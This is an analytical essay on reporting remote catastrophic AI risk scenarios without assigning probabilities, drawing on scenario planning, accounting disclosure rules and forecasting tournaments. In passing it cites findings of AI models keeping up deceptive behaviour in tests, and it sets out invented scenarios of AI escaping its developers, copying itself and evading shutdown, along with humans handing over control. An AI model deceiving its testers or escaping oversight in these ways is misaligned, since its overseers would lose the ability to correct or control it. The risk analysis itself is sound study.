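# Communicating remote catastrophic AI risk scenarios without assigning probabilities

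## What does it mean to report a remote catastrophe without a probability?

Reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe disasters that their authors think possible but do not expect. Some authors give each disaster a probability, but others don't, usually because there is little evidence for any particular figure. They instead use wording, order and layout to show how seriously readers should take each disaster. Planners, intelligence analysts and accountants faced the same problem long before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

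A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of major institutions or the permanent loss of human control. A permanent loss of control would count even if it killed no one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a similar threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Chin treats existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risks.

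A scenario describes a course of events. "AI could kill millions" is not a scenario because it doesn't describe how that would happen. The term "scenario" comes from scenario planning, the practice of preparing for several different futures. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reviews definitions from that field and derives a common definition of a scenario as a story about the future that involves outside forces, is possible and plausible, and belongs to a set of alternatives.

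An author's central expectation is what she thinks is most likely to happen, including the ordinary range around it. A remote scenario describes events that she thinks are possible but well outside that range. For example, if she expects AI-assisted fraud to grow by 10% to 50% next year, growth of 50% is the pessimistic end of her central expectation, while a worldwide banking collapse is a remote scenario.

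### Possible, plausible, probable

The sentence "AI could cause a pandemic" can mean that such a pandemic is possible, plausible or probable. People who write about the future often use these three words interchangeably, as van der Helm (2006) pointed out in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*. The futurist Joseph Voros, whose definitions Davies (2023) reproduces, calls a future possible if it "might" happen given knowledge that nobody has yet (his example is warp drive), and plausible if it "could" happen given the present understanding of physical laws and social processes. A probable future is one that is likely to happen.

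An author needs almost no evidence to call the pandemic possible. Calling it plausible requires a chain of steps that people already understand: someone obtains an AI tool for designing biological agents, uses the tool to make one, and releases the agent, which then spreads. Estimating the probability requires knowing how many people would try, how many of them would fail at each step, and how often the authorities would stop the rest. An author can therefore have good grounds for calling the pandemic possible and plausible, but hardly any for giving a probability.

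Being possible is not enough to justify including a scenario in a report, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, remark that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. The useful claim is that a scenario is plausible, which falls between calling it possible and calling it probable, but this is also the hardest of the three to define. Ramírez and Selin, in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), thought that the field had separated plausibility from probability too rigidly. They have a point, because someone who calls a step in a story implausible usually means that it is very unlikely. Plausibility therefore depends partly on likelihood, but it is still a much weaker claim than probability, since ten incompatible futures can all be plausible while at most one of them can have a probability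 above one half.

### Randomness and ignorance

Why would an author have grounds for plausibility and none for probability? Risk analysts distinguish uncertainty that comes from randomness (aleatoric, in their terms) from uncertainty that comes from ignorance (epistemic). Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates both with a die. (P(doom) is the common shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.)

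Someone has seen three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. If she has to give the probability of rolling a star, 1/3 is a reasonable answer, because a third of the faces she has seen carry one. If she is asked how confident the evidence allows her to be in a star, the answer is 1/6, because she knows of only one star among the six faces. If she is asked how far the evidence leaves a star possible, the answer is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also carry stars. Dempster-Shafer theory calls the last two quantities Belief and Plausibility. The roll is random, but the hidden faces are fixed, and calculations about rolling dice can't tell her what is on them.

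When events recur, uncertainty about them can be mostly randomness. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, though much is still unknown about attackers' motives and methods. For an AI catastrophe, the uncertainty is mostly ignorance. Lohn cites evidence that AI models maintain deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time, and an analysis in which models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. These frequencies are not enough to establish when a model would start deceiving people, how society would respond, or how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to a machine, and a probability of catastrophe depends on all of that.

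Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when the possible events are known but nobody can assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, claiming that with frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, nobody can even list all the possible events, as with a die whose number of faces is unknown. This is an extreme case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. The paper's remedy still involves probabilities, because analysts first imagine plausible catastrophes and then assign losses and probabilities to them.

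A catastrophe can be unprecedented and still have a knowable probability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* imagined a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of a moon heading straight for them. The commenter argued that they would be crazy to call their chance of extinction unknowable, because they know physics. The post's author agreed, but replied that with AI the mechanism is in dispute.

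His argument uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a person gives a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal her earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Lohn reports that two groups in one study were as far apart as a person who puts AI catastrophe at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3) and another who puts it at 0.1 per cent (1 to 999). If the theory that AI will end in disaster and its rival predict everything observed so far equally well, the ratio is 1 and both people keep the odds they started with, and another year of such data would leave those odds unchanged.

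The weak point is the supposition. The commenter objected that people who argue about AI doom rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and that there is a great deal of evidence about all three. That seems right. A theory on which AI systems learn to deceive their testers predicts different test results from one on which they do not, so the likelihood ratio will rarely be exactly 1. But it can stay close to 1 for a long time on the most important question, which is what happens after the systems become far more capable, and the two sides may draw opposite conclusions from the same test result. The case for ignorance therefore depends on the dispute over the mechanism, and it should weaken as researchers settle parts of that dispute.

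### A number withheld and no number to give

Two authors can describe a scenario in the same words and leave out its probability for different reasons. One thinks the scenario has a 2 per cent chance of happening but omits the figure because she expects newspapers to print it without the caveats. The other has tried to estimate the probability and finds 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent about equally defensible.

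*Multiple plausible futures*, a guide to describing uncertainty through scenarios, states that an author can use scenarios even when she thinks one future is likelier than the others, or could assign probabilities. Doing so discards that information, but a reader can still learn what she thinks by asking for her number. An author who has no estimate would have to make one up if a reader pressed for it.

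The second author can fairly say "I have no probability to give" even though she could name a number if somebody insisted, because she has no reason to prefer that number to one a hundred times larger. Some would deny that such an author exists, since a p(doom) is a subjective probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a subjective probability measures a person's degree of rational belief given the evidence, not a frequency in the world. On that view, anyone can produce one, provided that her degrees of belief are consistent with each other. This is true, but being able to produce a number does not give her a reason to prefer it to another.

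A third position, less discussed but probably very common, is that the author never tried to estimate a probability. Chin's paper maps routes from AI systems to catastrophe and lists among its limitations that it does not attempt to assign probabilities or severity. That leaves open whether anyone could. An author ought to say in a sentence which of the three positions she is in, because otherwise readers have to guess why there is no number.

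### "Remote" is already a claim about likelihood

Calling a scenario remote loosely describes its likelihood, even without a number. US accountants have worked with the term for half a century.

American companies must decide what to tell investors about a loss contingency, which is an existing situation, such as a pending lawsuit, that may or may not end in a loss. The rule, now called ASC 450, dates from the 1970s. PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975) excerpts the original text, which divides likelihood into three tiers and sets a duty for each.

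| Tier | Definition | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | The event is likely to occur | Record the loss in its accounts if it can reasonably estimate the amount; if it cannot, disclose the contingency |
| Reasonably possible | The chance is more than remote but less than likely | Describe the contingency and estimate the loss, or state that it cannot |
| Remote | The chance is slight | In general, nothing |

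The definitions contain no numerical thresholds, and companies have to use judgement, as Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* notes. "Remote" means slight, and "reasonably possible" means more than remote. People interpret "remote" differently. In *Auditors interpretations of 'in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, Shying asked 55 auditors in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, who work with international standards, for the lowest probability they associated with the word. The national averages ran from about 9 to 12 per cent, with standard deviations roughly as large as the averages. In *Miscommunication Of Uncertainties In Financial Statements*, Capriotti and Waldrup (2005) asked 81 loan officers at a regional bank for a range, which averaged 5 to 17 per cent.

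Capriotti and Waldrup also ran an experiment in which loan officers rated a borrower's riskiness before and after learning of a possible loss. Those who read that the loss was "remote" raised their rating by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.90 for those who read "10% to 20%". The groups had only 12 and 13 people, so the difference for "remote" alone is weak evidence, but across all three tiers combined, numbers led to significantly larger revisions than words did.

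"Remote" means a smaller probability to intelligence analysts than to loan officers. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, pairs "remote" with "almost no chance". *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from the cybersecurity organisation CIS, has a chart with the same pairing and gives it a range of 1 to 5 per cent. A one-in-ten chance, which the average loan officer considers remote, is twice the top of that range.

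The accounting rule also generally lets a company stay silent about a loss it judges remote, however large the loss would be. In 2010 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rule, proposed requiring disclosure of some remote losses with a "potentially severe impact" (Gibson Dunn, 2010). Companies feared that wider disclosure would damage them in court. The board received 339 letters on the draft and abandoned the project in July 2012 by five votes to two, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Cancels Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project*. An author writing about catastrophic risk can't leave out severe events just because they are remote, since their severity is her reason for mentioning them.

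### Four devices and an invented specimen

An author can report such events without numbers in four main ways. She can publish a scenario set, which presents several scenarios side by side to show a range of possible futures. She can use separate reporting, which puts the remote scenarios in their own chapter or box, away from her central expectation. She can sort them into qualitative tiers, which are a few ordered categories such as "very low" and "low", or the three tiers of ASC 450. And she can add a disclaimer that says what a scenario is not, such as "this is not a forecast".

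The invented example below, attributed to a fictional research institute, makes these devices easier to compare. The institute's central expectation for the next ten years is that AI spreads through offices, software and laboratories, with more fraud and cyber intrusion, painful job losses in some trades, and occasional serious accidents that institutions manage to contain. The institute then describes four scenarios that it thinks are possible but well outside that expectation.

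| Invented scenario | Course of events | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A. Attack on power grids | A hostile group uses an AI model to find flaws in grid control software and shuts down the grids of several countries at once | Weeks without power; mass death as hospitals, water and heating fail |
| B. Pandemic | A small group uses AI tools to design, produce and release a contagious agent | Millions of deaths |
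| C. Handover of decisions | Companies and governments pass one decision after another to AI systems, until people can no longer overrule the systems or manage without them | Permanent loss of human control, with no single moment of failure |
| D. Escape | An AI system gets out of its developer's computers, copies itself widely and gathers money and computing power faster than anyone can shut it down | Permanent loss of human control, possibly mass death |

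The four scenarios loosely follow the pathways that Chin maps for cyber attack, biological weapons, and gradual and sudden loss of control. Each describes one of many routes to its outcome. For example, a different attack could bring down the same grids as in scenario A, so even a well-founded probability for that scenario would not be the probability of an AI-aided blackout.

The four pathways also differ in how much anyone knows about them. Chin offers a historical parallel for each. The parallel for A is Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and for B it is the 2001 anthrax attack, which killed five people in the United States. Both were acts of the same kind as those in the pathways, on a far smaller scale. The parallel for C is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to erase almost a trillion dollars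 of market value in under half an hour before prices rebounded, and for D it is the Chilean military coup of 1973, in which no machine took part. These last two are only analogies, so much less follows from them. The early steps of C also look like ordinary adoption of AI and fit the institute's central expectation, so only the point at which nobody can reverse them is remote.

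## Is a probability of AI catastrophe worth stating?

The fictional institute could have printed a percentage beside each of its four scenarios, and many people who study AI risk would have wanted one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would have advised against it. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes governments' use of such percentages. They don't mind academics or companies forecasting human extinction for their own purposes. But they argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and if it acts on a forecast, the forecaster must be able to supply that justification.

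### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can persuade a sceptic. She can point to similar past cases, calculate the probability from a theory the sceptic also accepts, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Somebody always has to decide who counts as similar, but for car accidents that decision might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, thinks the method also works for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, yet a forecaster could have classed a Greek exit with other failed negotiations, or with other withdrawals from international agreements.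 For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from any of these whether superintelligent AI is possible, or whether people would lose control of it.

That may be right, but people on both sides do reason from past cases. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Both starting points are defensible, and neither side has a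 way of choosing between them that the other would accept. An insurer that makes a debatable choice of drivers is off by 20 per cent, but here the choice of past cases helps to explain why the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

A long list of past cases is not enough either if all of them were small. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used published data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The deaths per attack follow a power law, which means that attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. Extrapolating this pattern to the whole world population gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. As titotal points out, this figure should not be taken very seriously. The data span about three orders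 of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more, so a slightly steeper decline beyond the data could cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand.

Theory can fill such a gap when the system is purely physical. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as they grow in size. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests, along with physics, to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it must do roughly as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it does not address control of the AI.

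That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. They consider it the best exercise of its kind, but found that participants supported their forecasts with speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's speculation deserves more weight than anyone else's, though they don't object to speculation itself.

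### Keeping score on rare events

A forecaster who can't explain her figure might still point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a separate set of events. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates the chance of every rarer event. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to tell from the two records, with 95 per cent confidence, that F is the better forecaster.

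Only one event in a hundred falls below G's floor. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, G loses something like 0.01 on each such event, or about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per event when averaged over all events. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), and N has to reach roughly a hundred million before that is much smaller than 0.0001. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, G loses even less, and N has to reach about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

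This conclusion is too strong. Nearly all the luck in the example comes from ordinary events, which F and G forecast equally well, and it would cancel out if they forecast the same events. If both forecast a thousand events that G puts at 1 per cent, G's figures imply that about ten will happen and F's imply about five, and the actual count will usually be closer to F's figure. Even fewer events are needed to expose a forecaster who says 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million. If she were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

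We can check a forecaster on rare events of familiar kinds, such as floods on particular rivers. But nobody can collect 300 independent opportunities for an AI catastrophe, and a good record on floods helps only if the skill carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is very good at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her election record is no reason to believe her about aliens. This objection is stronger than the one that depends on the arithmetic.

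### How far apart the estimates are

The XPT brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with training and a strong record in forecasting. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates for extinction ranging from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

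In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the study, whose starting medians match the figures of 25 and 0.1 per cent that Lohn cites. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, found through staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the two sides hardly converged.

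| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the XPT | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the XPT | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 25% at the start, 20% at the end |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.10% at the start, 0.12% at the end |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | AI causes human extinction | 2% |
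| College graduates, asked to complete "1 in X" | AI causes human extinction | 1 in 30 million |

The 2023 study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, in which humanity's yearly output stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or its population stays below one million for at least a million years. A disaster that killed four billion people would not count if the survivors recovered within that time. The fictional institute's scenario C, the handover of decisions, would not count either if people lost control permanently but remained numerous and rich. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent therefore does not show how likely they think scenario C is.

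The groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, which included the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The median was 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Much of the disagreement is about when AI will end badly rather than whether it will, which readers cannot see from the figures for 2100 alone.

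The last two rows of the table are harder to explain away. titotal quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's account of a survey of 912 college graduates, who first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, members of the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to numbers one has just seen, though people may also give higher answers in percentages because hardly anyone thinks in millionths of a per cent. Experts who have spent months on the question may give steadier answers than these members of the public, but it is hard to say what belief the 2 per cent measured.

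Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group's forecast was better. If no existential catastrophe has occurred by then, the concerned group will have given that outcome a probability of 80 per cent and the sceptics 99.88 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 99.88/80, or about 1.25, so a person who had thought the two views equally credible would then favour the sceptics by odds of only 5 to 4. If a catastrophe has occurred, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

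### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the next five years instead of the century. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

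For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For instance, an expert who was fairly sure of minor harm but feared something much worse could put 70 points on "minor" and 10 on "catastrophic". Each expert did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

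Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more.

These figures don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe, though many readers will want to combine them. Saeri and colleagues never asked for the joint probability, and they warn against inferring that a catastrophe is likely. Taken at face value, their averages would fit almost any answer from 21.5 per cent (if the other catastrophes happened only alongside the likeliest one) to near certainty. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent, but the catastrophes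 are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks.

The word "catastrophic" also needs care, because it covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to such things as democratic norms. One expert may have had a pandemic in mind and another a financial crash, yet the average combined their answers. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. They also acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk, that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that the averages summarise what experts believe rather than measure real-world frequencies.

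These are good disclaimers, and the study shows that percentages need them as much as stories do. But the warning against combining the figures is in a footnote, while the finding about 18 of 24 risks is in the abstract. Saeri and colleagues also say that many risk frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That comparison makes sense only if the 10 per cent is roughly correct, and people may sincerely believe a figure that is far off.

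### What a number is good for

People who defend numbers can accept much of this criticism and still point out that everyone makes claims about the future, with or without figures. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. In their view this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their limit for a techno-optimist, though not their estimate of the risk, at about 0.015 per cent. That figure shows how far they are from Khan much better than the word "negligible", which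 readers will interpret in different ways.

Numbers can also show where a disagreement lies. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. Someone told only that one group feared AI and the other did not might have missed this agreement and assumed that the sceptics doubted AI would ever become powerful. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

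The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that will be answered soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers should change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Comparing verbal descriptions of the risk could not have produced this result. It is disappointing but useful, because it suggests that the dispute will outlast most of the evidence due this decade.

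A series of probabilities can show a gradual change of opinion that would be harder to see in words. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers and magazines were still publishing confident articles on why Russia would not invade Ukraine. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's probability of an invasion rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded.

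Replacing a probability with a label discards information. Suppose an author thinks one kind of event has a 4 per cent chance of happening and another has a 0.2 per cent chance, but calls both "very low". Out of a thousand events of each kind, she expects 40 of the first to happen and 2 of the second. A reader who takes "very low" to mean about 2 per cent expects 20 of each and will prepare equally for both. The lost information matters only if the author can tell 4 per cent events from 0.2 per cent ones. One can test this by rounding her past forecasts to a few categories and checking whether her accuracy score gets worse. The test requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which exist for elections and wars but not for AI catastrophes.

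The argument that stating a number makes forecasters accountable has the same limit. Readers can remember a number that turned out to be embarrassingly wrong when they judge the forecaster's next one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for near, well-defined events, and they favour forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on realistic tasks or effects on the labour market. The value of stating a number for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether people who forecast milestones well also forecast catastrophes well.

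### Does skill on short-run questions carry over?

The XPT was partly an attempt to find out whether such a probability is worth stating. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the 169 participants did. They underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and domain experts 8.6 per cent.

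The superforecasters' stated forecasts revealed that they had underestimated the speed of AI progress, but that error doesn't show that their 0.38 per cent estimate for extinction is also too low. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Underestimating AI progress undermines only one of the sceptics' reasons for optimism, because an AI winning medals sooner than they expected is not much evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone.

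A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and the individual forecasters, though far better than members of the public, did not beat the simple assumptions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those assumptions did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are a poor test of who can foresee a sharp break with the past.

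Karger and colleagues give another reason to doubt that more short-run questions would help. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If people with very different views of 2100 expect much the same of next year, next year's results can't show which of them to trust. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is too distant to embarrass them. They still think such tournaments can inform high-stakes debates, but they accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

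### Ranges and conditional probabilities

An author who doubts any single figure can still give a range, or a probability conditional on a stated assumption. Some people who build risk models take roughly this position. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They want numbers because without them a regulator can't easily compare risks or judge whether a precaution is worth taking. Yet they admit that nobody can validate a model of an AI catastrophe in the usual way, by checking it against outcomes, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose. They also warn against overconfidence in point estimates, because small changes in the assumptions can overturn a model's results.

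Participants in the workshop saw more promise in combining many weak sources of evidence into estimates that are right to within an order of magnitude. Jackson and colleagues also recommend running several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage from AI-aided cyberattacks and still rank the same precaution first, and the ranking may matter more to someone choosing between precautions.

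A range also conveys an author's uncertainty more accurately than an average does. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of the figures they find credible. For the author who finds 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent about equally defensible, that mean is 5.05 per cent, about half her higher figure and fifty times her lower one. A reader who sees "5 per cent" will think she holds a moderate view, when she has little idea what the probability is.

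Whether a wide range is useful depends on the decision. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought that the same policies were warranted whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. If so, a range from 1 to 25 per cent is all a government needs. If the right policy changes somewhere inside the range, the government has to find more evidence or use a decision rule that doesn't require a probability.

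Conditional probabilities show how an estimate would change if a particular event did or didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and names a development that has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Her 25 per cent may be worthless as a measurement, but a policymaker can still learn which development would reassure her, and by how much.

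Splitting a catastrophe into steps can produce too low a probability if the steps are treated as independent. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the race into six stages and assumed a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, which comes to 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so Silver should have assumed a higher chance of surviving each later stage. Similarly, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, yet most current risk models treat such steps as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues. This tends to make a long chain of attack look less likely than it is. Correcting the mistake is laborious, since a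 risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

The fictional institute could use conditional probabilities for part of its list. For scenario A, the attack on power grids, it could use records of past intrusions and tests of AI models on hacking tasks. These might support a range for the chance that a capable group with an AI model, if it tried, would get into the control software of one electricity company. The institute has no such evidence for the step from one company to the grids of several countries, so it should say so and give no estimate for that step. Scenario D, the escape, depends on what an AI system far more capable than today's would try to do and on whether anyone could shut it down. Tests of current systems are relevant to both questions, but nobody knows how far the results will carry over, so a percentage for D would reflect the institute's temperament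 more than the risk.

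## Which remote scenarios should be listed?

A reader of the fictional institute's list could ask why it includes a pandemic but no war, or why it has four scenarios instead of forty. If the institute assigned probabilities, it could answer that it kept every scenario above one in a thousand. Because it doesn't, it needs another way to find scenarios and another rule for choosing which to keep.

### Building a scenario set

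People who build scenario sets usually start by choosing drivers, the uncertain factors that will shape the future they care about. They give each driver a few possible values and list every combination of those values. They then discard the ones that don't make sense and write the rest as stories. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for example, has two drivers, advances in AI and trends in talent, and four futures for 2030.

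Suppose the institute wants to find ways people could lose control of AI. Its first driver is whether the best AI systems in ten years are about as capable as today's or far more capable than people. Its second is whether people can switch the systems off, depend on them too much to do so, or fail because the systems evade shutdown. This gives six combinations.

| | People can switch the systems off | People depend on them too much | The systems evade every attempt |
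|---|---|---|---|
| About as capable as today's | No loss of control | Mediocre AI systems run payments, hospitals and power grids, and nobody remembers how to do the work without them | Discarded |
| Far more capable than people | No loss of control | Scenario C (handover of decisions), with systems that do the work better than anyone could | Scenario D (escape) |

The institute discards one combination because it thinks a system would need far greater abilities than today's to evade everyone permanently. Two of the remaining five involve no loss of control, which leaves three candidates for the list. One of them is new. The institute first wrote scenario C with very capable systems in mind, but now sees that mediocre ones might be enough.

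Discarding a combination takes judgement, and someone with a higher opinion of today's systems would have kept all six. The choice of drivers matters even more. Neither of these two involves attackers, so no combination of their values can produce scenario A (the attack on power grids) or scenario B (the pandemic). The institute could add drivers, but five drivers with three values each make 243 combinations, which is too many stories to expect anyone to read.

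Published sets therefore contain only a handful of scenarios. For *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which combines the values of several drivers. They arrived at five futures, ranging from a new AI winter, when progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Their employer, the Centre for Future Generations, explains in *The future of AI* that it chose the five for being diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. This makes sense for planners who want to test a policy against very different futures, but a plausible scenario can be left out because it resembles another one.

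The Centre for Future Generations also borrowed from older scenario exercises outside AI. Shell's energy scenarios, for instance, cover supply bottlenecks and resource shortages, which could slow AI down by limiting its hardware and electricity. Such borrowing is an easy way to find drivers that AI specialists might overlook.

### What should a scenario have to pass?

A grid produces some candidate scenarios, and brainstorming produces many more because almost anything is conceivable. If the institute lists the planet-cooling AI from the XPT, it will have trouble excluding any other scenario.

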